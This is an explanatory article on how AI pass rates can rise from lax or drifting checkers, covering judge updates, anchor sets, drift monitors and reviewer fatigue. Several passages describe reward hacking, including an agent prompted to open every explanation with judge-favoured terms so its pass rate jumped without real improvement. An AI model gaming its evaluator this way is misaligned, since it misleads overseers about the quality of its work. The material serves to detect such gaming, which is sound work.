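# When rising pass rates reflect a weaker checker instead of a better AI model

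## What a pass rate measures and why it can rise

A pass rate is the share of an AI system's outputs that a checker accepts. The checker may be a suite of automated tests, a second AI model acting as judge, or a person who reads the work. Developers use pass rates to compare versions of a model and decide on releases, and they train models to raise them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that teams without good evaluations tend to find problems only in production, where fixing one failure causes another.

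A pass rate depends on both the quality of the outputs and the checker's mistakes, so a change in either can raise it. Most people conclude from a rise that the outputs got better, which is often but not always true.

A company might run a coding assistant that answers programmers' requests with short pieces of code. It gets thousands of requests a day, too many for people to check the answers, so a second language model reads each request with its answer and returns "pass" or "fail". The assistant is the generator, and the second model is the checker, usually called a model judge or LLM judge (for "large language model"). A "pass" is supposed to mean that the answer meets some standard, such as that an experienced engineer would accept the code as correct. The true quality, θ (theta), is the share of answers that meet this standard. The company never sees θ, only the pass rate, p, which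 is the share of answers the checker passes.

The gap between p and θ depends on two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity, q1, is the share of good answers it passes. Its specificity, q0, is the share of bad answers it fails. The false-pass rate, the share of bad answers it passes, is therefore 1 − q0.

A checker can have high sensitivity but low specificity, or the reverse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that passes everything. It accepts every correct answer (perfect sensitivity) and rejects no incorrect ones (zero specificity), so the pass rate is 100% for any generator. Real checkers also err in the opposite direction. *Veritas* (2026) is a system that automatically writes checkers for tasks an AI agent does on a computer. In tests, its checkers rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but accepted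 only 45% of the reference solutions.

### The pass-rate identity

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 are good and 400 bad. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, so it passes 570 of the good answers (95%) and 40 of the bad ones (10%). In total it passes 610 answers, a pass rate of 61%.

In words, the pass rate is the share of good outputs times the sensitivity, plus the share of bad outputs times the false-pass rate. In symbols:

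p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes this relation from the statistics of measurement error, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The relation follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any checker, provided every output is either good or bad and every verdict is either pass or fail.

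Now let the judge get worse, and then the assistant too:

| Case | θ | q1 | q0 | Pass rate | False passes as a share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 61% | 7% |
| Only specificity falls | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 69% | 17% |
| Quality and specificity both fall | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 70% | 26% |

When only specificity falls, the assistant still writes 600 good answers in 1,000 and the judge still passes 570 of them. But the judge now passes 120 bad answers instead of 40, so the pass rate rises eight points with no change in the code. Anyone who receives only the passed answers is worse off, because about one in six of those answers is now bad.

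When both fall, the assistant writes 550 good answers and 450 bad ones. The judge passes about 522 of the good answers and 180 of the bad ones, so the score rises by nine points even though quality has dropped by five.

Rearranging the identity shows why the score alone cannot settle which of these has happened:

p = (q0 + q1 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0)

The bracketed term is known as Youden's J, a standard summary of a test's quality. For the judge at the starting point, J is 0.85, so the pass rate is 0.85·θ + 0.10, and a real gain of ten points raises it by only eight and a half. A 69% pass rate from this judge implies true quality of about 0.69, a real improvement of nine points. A laxer judge could produce the same pass rate with no improvement at all. The pass rate alone can't distinguish these cases because it depends on three unknowns: true quality and the judge's two error rates. The error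 rates can be estimated from outputs that humans have also labelled.

An imperfect judge can understate a generator's quality as well as overstate it. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 overstates quality when θ is below 75% and understates it above, because a strong generator produces few bad outputs for the judge to wrongly accept and many good ones for it to wrongly reject. This kind of bias distorts estimates of θ, but it does much less harm to comparisons over time as long as it stays constant.

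Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes this precise for a before-and-after comparison. If the judge errs equally often on both versions of a system, the difference in pass rates is the true difference multiplied by J: smaller than the truth, but with the right sign whenever J is positive. If the error rates differ between the versions, two more terms appear:

change in p = J·(change in θ) + θ·(change in q1) − (1 − θ)·(change in q0)

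Here J is the old version's value, and θ, where it stands alone, is the new version's. From the first row of the table to the third, the drop in quality contributes 0.85 × (−5), or −4.25 points, and the drop in specificity contributes 0.45 × 30, or +13.5 points. Their sum is the observed rise of 9.25 points.

The same arithmetic can hide an improvement. In Schultzberg's example, the new version is actually 2.0 points better, but the pass rate falls by 0.25 points because the judge is three points less sensitive to the new version's outputs. Running more test tasks does not fix this, because a larger sample only narrows the error bars around a biased estimate.

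### Four explanations of a rise

The simplest explanation for a higher pass rate is that the outputs are better. In that case, θ has risen, the judge's error rates have not changed, and the pass rate has risen by only J times the increase in θ.

Another cause is checker drift, a change in how the checker scores the same outputs. The company may have moved to a new release of the judge model, or someone may have reworded its instructions. Human reviewers drift too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker, which compares the final answer with a key, rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model acting as checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. With these error rates, the identity gives a generator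 that is right 60% of the time a pass rate of 54% under the rule-based checker and 64% under the model. Switching from the rule-based checker to the model would therefore raise the pass rate by ten points without any improvement in the generator.

Switching from one model judge to another can also change the errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares how often different judges' verdicts flip when the answers change position. The rate was 32% for one small model and between 12% and 15% for several releases of a larger one. The pass rate also rises, through q1, when a judge improves by no longer rejecting good code, and the new rate may then be more accurate than the old one.

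A pass rate can also rise through adaptation, in which the generator changes so that its bad outputs are more likely to pass, while the checker stays the same. Suppose the judge is more likely to pass code that has confident comments and a tidy layout. If an assistant learns to add them, more of its broken code will pass, and specificity will fall even though the judge hasn't changed. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gains score in ways that do not serve the intended goal. Adaptation usually happens through training, but it can also happen through selection. A team that tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the highest pass rate is selecting partly for good answers and partly for false passes.

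Finally, the mix of requests may have changed. If more of this month's requests are easy, the assistant gets a larger share right and the pass rate rises, even though neither the assistant nor the checker has changed.

Several of these can happen at once. A new release of an assistant may be better at both coding and sounding right, and it may arrive in the same week as a new judge.

### How an unchanged checker gets worse

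q1 and q0 are averages over the outputs a checker receives, so they can change when those outputs change, even if the checker stays the same. The *Veritas* checkers, for example, rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing, but only 89% of the incorrect attempts made by cutting or corrupting a reference solution.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model grade the answers of all 15 without a key. Sensitivity was high nearly everywhere, but specificity depended heavily on which model had written the answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B.

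Case studies suggested that weak models' errors are easy for a judge to spot because they are on the surface, such as a solution contradicting itself halfway through. Strong models tend to make one mistake early and then reason from it consistently, so the result looks like a sound solution. A larger count of errors supported this explanation, with fewer surface errors in the solutions from stronger models.

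A specificity of 17% inflates the score and masks real improvement. If sensitivity is, say, 0.95, J is 0.12. The pass rate then can't drop below 83%, however bad the outputs are, and ten points of real improvement raise it by only 1.2 points.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern on harder mathematics with three commercial models as judges. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in that of the other two. As a generator becomes more capable, its remaining mistakes become harder to catch, even if it was not trained against the judge.

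Sensitivity can shift as well. Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognise correct answers less reliably on hard problems, apparently because a judge often compares the answer with its own solution, which is wrong. Sensitivity can also differ sharply between two generators on the same questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to judge two small models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was right on 76.6% of the questions and Qwen 2.5 7B on 71.8%, but the judge passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. Replacing Gemma with Qwen and keeping the same judge would have raised the pass rate by nearly 13 percentage points while accuracy fell by about 5.

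That reversal came mostly from the judge rejecting correct answers, not from false passes. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its specificity on this material was poor, below 0.40 for both models, so this case is probably worse than most in practice. Some of the rejections may also have been fair, because the judge read the reasoning with the final answer removed, and a model can pick the right letter for a wrong reason.

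Even a small habit of the generator can raise the pass rate. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic engineer, Buleandra, found that a newer model scored well above its predecessor on a test that involved database queries. Before reporting the gain to the company's researchers, Buleandra read the transcripts and noticed that the newer model tended to cap the number of rows its queries returned. The cap happened to avoid a defect in the harness, the software that runs the model through the test. After the harness was fixed, much of the improvement disappeared.

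*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the false-pass rate depends on the individual output as much as on the checker, and that a checker should be tested on its generator's own errors. A checker can be very good at catching random mistakes and still miss the ones its generator tends to make.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

Many developers also use the checker to train the generator through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned more. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the loop as "sample a completion, verify it, and update." *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards that come from a model of human preferences, from an AI judge, and from automatic checks such as unit tests, which run a program on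 set inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training method, the assistant writes a group of answers to the same request, say eight. The judge gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

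Suppose three of the eight answers pass, two of them good and one a false pass. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. The false pass gets the same advantage as the two good answers because the algorithm uses only the checker's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false passes.

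False passes do more harm when they depend on some feature of the answer, such as a particular opening phrase, than when they occur at random. The model can learn to produce the feature, and each round of training makes it more common, whereas random false passes give the model no pattern to learn.

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wang and colleagues describe how this happens in training. Early on, the outputs that score well also tend to be better. Stronger optimisation pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, and for these a high score is much weaker evidence of quality. A company that measured its judge's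 error rates before training therefore has to measure them again afterwards, on the generator's new outputs.

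## When a model judge is updated, and how fixed anchors reveal it

When a company moves its judge to a new model release, the pass rate can change suddenly even though the assistant is the same. To measure how much of the change comes from the judge, the company can have the old and new versions score the same existing answers from the assistant. Any consistent difference in the verdicts must then come from the judge. If people have also labelled those answers, the answers and their labels form an anchor set, which stays fixed while the current judge scores the answers again at intervals.

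Suppose the set holds 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. Both judges pass 95 of the good answers, but the old judge passes 10 of the bad ones and the new judge passes 30. Specificity has therefore dropped from 0.90 to 0.70, the same drop that raised the coding assistant's pass rate by eight points in the earlier example.

### Newer judges are not reliably better

A newer judge is only sometimes an upgrade, though teams tend to treat it as one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares successive models as judges of the same answers, using four datasets with human labels. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers, moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion one raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. The same step also helped on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers. No other step between neighbouring models gave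 a statistically significant gain after correcting for the number of comparisons. Neighbouring releases of MiniMax's M2 model never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points on the paired comparisons. On a third dataset, PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was no more accurate than the smallest one (77% against 78%).

An average can also hide large changes in the results it combines. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied judges that grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 56% to 36% on one test collection. With another set, the same replacement raised it from 39% to 45%.

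Yu and colleagues also counted regressions, cases where the older version matched the human grade and the newer one did not. With the first set of instructions, the regression rate was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, and 28.0% between the two GPT models. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which agreed with people more often than its predecessor did, had a regression rate of 5.7%.

### Three updates scored on the same proposals

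Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common guess that newer judges are harsher, which would make pass rates fall after an update. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Because the parameters of open-weight models can be downloaded, the researchers could make sure each version stayed the same throughout. They also preregistered the study, recording the prompts, analysis code and planned tests before each stage produced any scores, so they could not choose an analysis afterwards to suit the results.

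The 348 proposals came from submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, and human reviewers had already rated them and identified their flaws. Forty-eight served as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary). The other 300 formed a pool representing a judge's everyday work. The table gives each shift in standard deviations of the scores. "Separation" is the difference between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations, so a higher number means the judge tells them apart better.

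| Update | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation, old → new | Share of top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

The evidence that Qwen became more lenient is strong, because the shift was about the same size on the anchors and on the pool. The direction of Gemma's shift is uncertain. On the pool, the 95% interval runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter, and the anchor result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Qwen's shift shows that newer judges are not always stricter, but three updates are weak evidence about which direction is more common.

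The average score is the wrong measure for Mistral because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. A pass mark at or below that score would pass at least 93% of proposals, and a mark just above it would fail at least 93%, whatever their quality.

The new Mistral version also replaced 59% of the proposals in the old version's top 30%, but some of that turnover is noise. When Zhang and Yang had each judge score the pool a second time, the old Mistral version replaced 38% of its own top selection. They estimate that the update added about 14 points of turnover beyond the average within a single version. The old Mistral judge was already unreliable, so the 59% overstates the update's effect.

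Only the final scores collapsed. Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote a different justification for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. The same two versions also judged 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with a planted bug. The new version was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient on code, but its scores did not collapse, so testing the update only on code would not have revealed the problem with proposals.

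Yu and colleagues found a milder version of the same fault. They had a Gemini model classify the regressions within the Gemini Flash family. Under the more complex of their two sets of instructions, the newer version reasoned soundly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning in 18% of the cases.

Zhang and Yang also tested whether the newer judges scored differently because they knew more about the subject. If so, giving both versions the same facts about a proposal should bring their scores together. Doing this narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is within the range of chance, and irrelevant facts in the same format had at least as much effect. The relevant facts were basic ones that another model had extracted, so better evidence from experts might still narrow the gap.

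### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang sort these changes into three classes, using a simple model of how a judge arrives at a score:

score(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of proposal x on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b is a fixed offset, and g converts the total into a score.

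If only b changes, the origin of the scale has moved. All proposals move up or down together on the underlying scale, and their order stays the same. Calibration fixes this by using the anchors to work out a conversion between old and new scores.

If w changes, the order can change too. Suppose the old judge weighted soundness and novelty equally. Proposal A, with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B, with 4 for soundness and 8 for novelty, both scored 6. A new judge that gives soundness three-quarters of the weight scores A at 7 and B at 5. No conversion table can turn the old scores into the new ones, because the same 6 would have to become both a 7 and a 5. The company has to rescore the old outputs with the new judge or keep the old judge.

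If g becomes nearly flat, the judge has lost resolution, as Mistral did on proposals. Its assessments may still differ, but its scores barely do. Calibration cannot help because the scores have almost no variation left to convert, so the remedy is to avoid using the new judge for that task, at least with that prompt.

Gemma shows why the average cannot distinguish these classes. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average. In pass/fail terms, the new version would probably reject more bad proposals and accept more good ones, improving both specificity and sensitivity while the pass rate stayed about the same. Its scores also followed the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than the other five judges'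 scores did. An update can therefore give the company a better judge even if the new scores are no longer comparable with past ones.

Even when the origin accounts for most of the change, calibration can make average scores comparable again without recovering the individual verdicts. A conversion fitted on 40 randomly chosen pool proposals typically removed about three-quarters of Qwen's average shift, but a straight-line conversion fitted on the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation from one proposal to the next.

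### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose checking for the three classes before a new judge takes over, using a few dozen anchors from the same kind of work. The checks run in this order:

1. Resolution: does more than half the set receive the same score, or is the separation between clean and flawed anchors below 0.30? If so, do not deploy the new judge.
2. Order: do the two versions agree on the ranking less well than each version agrees with itself when it scores the set twice? If so, rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge.
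3. Origin: do the versions disagree about pass or fail on more than 10% of anchors? If so, calibrate.

They estimate that the check takes about 200 calls to the judge. Their audits of two commercial pairs took 288 calls each, because both versions in a pair scored 48 anchors three times. For a judge that still works, about 24 anchors were enough if the set was chosen to include both clean and flawed examples. When they instead picked eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws could not support the check.

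Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the commercial pairs were the first independent test. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the two disagreed about pass or fail on 12.5% of them at a pass mark of 6. DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its "flash" model. Both new judges still separated clean from flawed proposals well, and the audit result for both pairs was to calibrate. The researchers then had both GPT versions score 220 pool proposals. The versions disagreed about pass or fail on 33% of them before calibration and 19% after.

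The distinction between origin and order is one of degree. In every pair where Zhang and Yang measured both, the two versions agreed with each other less than each agreed with itself. That includes Qwen and GPT, which they treat as cases for calibration, but which would have needed rescoring on a strict reading of the second check.

### Following a judge that can change without notice

An audit before deployment only works if the company knows that its judge is about to change. If the judge runs on a provider's servers and the company uses it through an API, the provider may update it without saying so. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to keep checking the judge while it is in use and to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system it evaluates.

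The method starts with an ordinary quality monitor. A cheap judge scores every answer on several rubrics, such as helpfulness and correctness, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample. Statistical tests combine both sets of scores and raise an alarm if quality falls. But scores also fall if the strong judge becomes stricter, so the alarm doesn't show whether the assistant got worse or the judge changed.

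Li therefore adds an anchor set, which in the main experiments holds 200 answers with fixed human ratings. After every five answers from the live stream, the monitor picks one anchor at random and has the current strong judge score it again. It then calculates the gap by subtracting the human rating from the judge's score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. To rescale the gap to between 0 and 1, the method adds 1 and divides by 2, so a gap of zero becomes 0.5.

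Before monitoring begins, the original judge scores the whole anchor set, and the average rescaled gap becomes the baseline. A judge that has always been 0.1 too generous has a baseline of 0.55, and staying that generous does not trigger an alarm. The test checks for changes in the judge's bias, so it can't show whether the original judge was accurate.

The method uses a betting test to decide whether the gap has moved. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each anchor score arrives, bets that the gap will be above the baseline. The stake grows if the gap is above the baseline and shrinks if it is below. Wins and losses balance on average if the judge has not changed, but if it has become more lenient, wins outweigh losses and the stake tends to grow.

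Each score multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (rescaled gap − baseline)

where λ is the size of the bet. The method may use earlier anchor scores to choose λ, but not the one it is betting on. Suppose that the baseline is 0.50 and λ stays at 1, and that an update has made the judge too generous by 0.2 on average:

| Anchor | Human rating | Judge's score | Rescaled gap | Multiplier | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
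| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

Three anchors provide little evidence, but if the pattern repeats, the stake passes 100 at the 54th anchor, after about 270 live answers. A second bet, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become stricter.

The alarm level follows from Ville's inequality. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would finish with more than 1 on average, and the game would not be fair. The limit holds however long the run lasts and however often someone checks the stake. Five rubrics and two directions make ten bets. Li accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm overall, so each bet gets 1% and the alarm is set at 100.

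Two alarms can now go off, one for the quality monitor and one for the anchors, and they lead to one of three verdicts:

- "None", if neither alarm goes off.
- "Judge", if the anchor alarm goes off before the quality alarm, within a set number of answers after it, or on its own.
- "System", if the quality alarm goes off and the anchor alarm does not follow within that number.

This waiting period, the guard window, is needed because a judge that has become stricter lowers both the live scores and the anchor scores, and the quality alarm may go off first. With a window of 300 answers, if the quality alarm goes off at answer 600, the team waits until answer 900 before blaming the assistant. If the anchor alarm goes off at answer 780, the verdict is "judge". A longer window delays the verdict on a real decline but does not raise the limit on false anchor alarms.

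### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

A more familiar approach is the z-test, which checks whether the recent average gap is further from the baseline than chance would usually explain. At the 5% level, a single test raises a false alarm about one time in 20. Li says the usual practice is to rerun this test on a rolling window each time a new score arrives. The risk of a false alarm grows with each test, and would reach 64% after 20 independent tests. Tests on overlapping windows are not independent, so the risk grows more slowly, but it keeps growing for as long as the monitor runs.

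In Li's simulations, the rolling z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports the same problem in model rankings. When the results for six equally good models were checked 200 times, standard methods set to a 5% error rate wrongly ranked some models above others in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for a method designed for continuous checking. With a single check planned in advance, the standard methods were wrong only 3.3% to 3.6% of the time, so they are reliable if a team decides beforehand when to test, but not if it keeps testing until it finds a difference.

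The betting test is slower than the z-test. After a real update that made the judge slightly more lenient, it typically took about 500 answers to raise the alarm, compared with 130 for the z-test. Li also tried Page–Hinkley, a classical method for detecting changes, with its threshold tuned to limit false alarms. This kept false alarms to 8%, but the method detected the lenient update in only 8% of runs.

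### How well the verdicts held up

Li tested the full method on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, built from real answers and judge scores, with a change after the first 300. The main dataset was HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant answers that people rated on five rubrics. In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the average score on four of the five rubrics by 0.02 to 0.07. The method gave the verdict "judge" in all 60 runs.

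That success depended on the number of anchors and how often the judge scored them. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 answers, the method detected the same update in only 4 of 60 runs. On a second dataset, which contained text summaries, the method detected it in 50 of 60 runs using all 200 anchors.

The quality monitor responds only to falling scores, so the lenient update could not have led the method to identify the assistant as the cause. Li therefore ran a harder test with a stricter judge, using the same model with new instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered the live scores enough to set off the quality alarm. With a guard window of 300 answers, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the assistant in the other 10. With a window of 50, it was wrong in 29 runs. On the summaries, where the new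 instructions lowered scores further, it was right in all 120 runs.

In half of those 120 runs, the assistant had also become worse. "Judge" still counts as the correct verdict there, because a changed judge makes the quality alarm untrustworthy. A team that reads "judge" as "the assistant is fine" would miss a real decline. The method also missed some declines when the judge had not changed. With a window of 50, it identified 41 of 60, gave no verdict on 17, and wrongly attributed 2 to the judge.

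The quality alarm doesn't go off when the pass rate is rising, so only the anchors can reveal that the judge has changed. If the judge becomes more lenient while the answers get worse, the two changes can even cancel out and leave the live scores steady.

### What a pooled average hides

The quality monitor runs a separate test for each combination of rubric and topic, 30 in all on HelpSteer2. Li also tried pooling the topics and running one test per rubric. Whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, the separate tests detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but the pooled tests never did.

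The reason is that averaging across topics dilutes a drop in any one of them. If there are six equally common topics and quality on one falls by 0.24, the overall average falls by only 0.04, which is within the 0.05 margin that Li's tests allow for noise. The overall pass rate can rise while one kind of request gets much worse, if the others improve slightly. Testing each topic separately requires stronger evidence, because each test adds a chance of a false alarm. On HelpSteer2, the stake has to reach 300, instead of the 50 that five pooled tests would need.

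Li's anchor test has the same weakness, because it pools all topics to make the most of 200 anchors. If an update made the judge more lenient only on answers that contain code, the other anchors would make the change harder to detect.

### Where anchors fail

An anchor's score depends only on the fixed answer, its human label and the current judge, so the assistant cannot affect it. An anchor alarm therefore points to a change in the judge, but anchors cannot reveal whether the assistant has adapted to the judge. If the assistant learns to write bad answers that the judge accepts, those answers will not be in the anchor set. The judge will score the anchors as before and the gap will stay at the baseline, while false passes raise the pass rate.

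*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that reviews contracts and compliance documents. A model judge checked whether an AI agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers, and a second model rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score. The second model detected that the judge favoured certain terms, so it instructed the agent to start every explanation with a set passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. The judge had not changed, so anchors from before the rewrite would not have revealed the problem. Training can have the same effect. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment in which training models against a judge raised their pass rate on school mathematics while their accuracy stayed flat.

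A judge can also lose accuracy on new outputs when nobody has optimised against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three base models and three training methods to produce nine judges that choose the correct answer from a pair. They trained the judges on answers from older, weaker models to difficult mathematics problems. All nine were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy on those answers in every case, by up to 7.6 points, with little loss on the older ones. Anchors from the older models would have overstated the original judges' accuracy on newer answers, so a company needs to keep adding freshly labelled outputs from its current assistant to its anchors.

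Anchors can also give the wrong size for a shift. Gemma became 0.30 standard deviations stricter when measured on the anchors, but only 0.11 when measured on the pool. For the GPT pair, the anchors underestimated the shift, giving 0.45 compared with 0.73 on the pool. This can happen whenever an update affects good and bad outputs differently, because the average shift then depends on how many of each the set contains. If Zhang and Yang had drawn their anchors only from the weakest third of the pool, Gemma would have looked much stricter, and with only the strongest third, it would have looked more lenient. Anchors are therefore better for detecting that a judge has changed than for estimating how much the change has moved the pass rate. Estimating that requires both versions to score a random sample of current outputs.

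An anchor set also loses its value if anyone uses it to improve the judge. Wahi's team tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until it matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of them. It matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies about 41% on the 39 directories not used for tuning. The comparison is imperfect, because people scored the first 15 and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest. Still, a company that checked only the 15 would have thought its judge far better than it was.

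Anchors can also leak without the company's knowledge if they are public and end up in a new judge's training data. Zhang and Yang tested whether judges recognised the published papers behind the proposals. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the papers, and Qwen 3.5 recognised 12%. The two versions also differed more on the proposals that Qwen 3.6 recognised. Those proposals tended to be older and better, so recognition may not be the cause of the larger difference, but keeping anchors private avoids this uncertainty.

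Finally, the human labels record the standard that applied when people wrote them. If a company later decides that good code must also be secure, a judge that follows the new standard will disagree with the old labels more often, and the anchor alarm will go off even though the judge is doing what the company wants. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. The baseline then depends on the new labels, and human standards can drift too.

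## When human reviewers become easier to satisfy

A company that doubts its model judge usually has people label its anchors, and it may also have engineers read a sample of the assistant's answers each week. But people can become more lenient too. If the engineers pass a larger share of bad answers in June than in January, the pass rate rises with no change in the code, as it did with the laxer judge. Reviewers' standards can shift a little every week, whereas a judge model changes on a particular date.

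Reviewers can start to pass work they would once have rejected because they are tired from a long queue, have become more trusting after a run of good outputs, no longer expect errors because errors are so rare, or have changed their idea of what is acceptable. These are all forms of checker drift. Reviewers who haven't changed can also pass more bad work if the outputs become more persuasive but no more correct. This is adaptation, and having the reviewers reread old outputs would not reveal it.

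### Fatigue and trust

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how closely people read these requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

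Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. The low overall refusal rate is better supported than the decline within a session.

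Trust is harder to separate from fatigue. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some failed the visible checks, and some passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking how sure they were would have been little help in finding the missed defects.

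The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct output came in between. A single correct output may therefore undo the effect of a failure, though the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, the programmers did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). They improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had actually performed.

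### Errors too rare to expect

As an assistant improves, its bad answers become rarer, and people are worse at spotting rare things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

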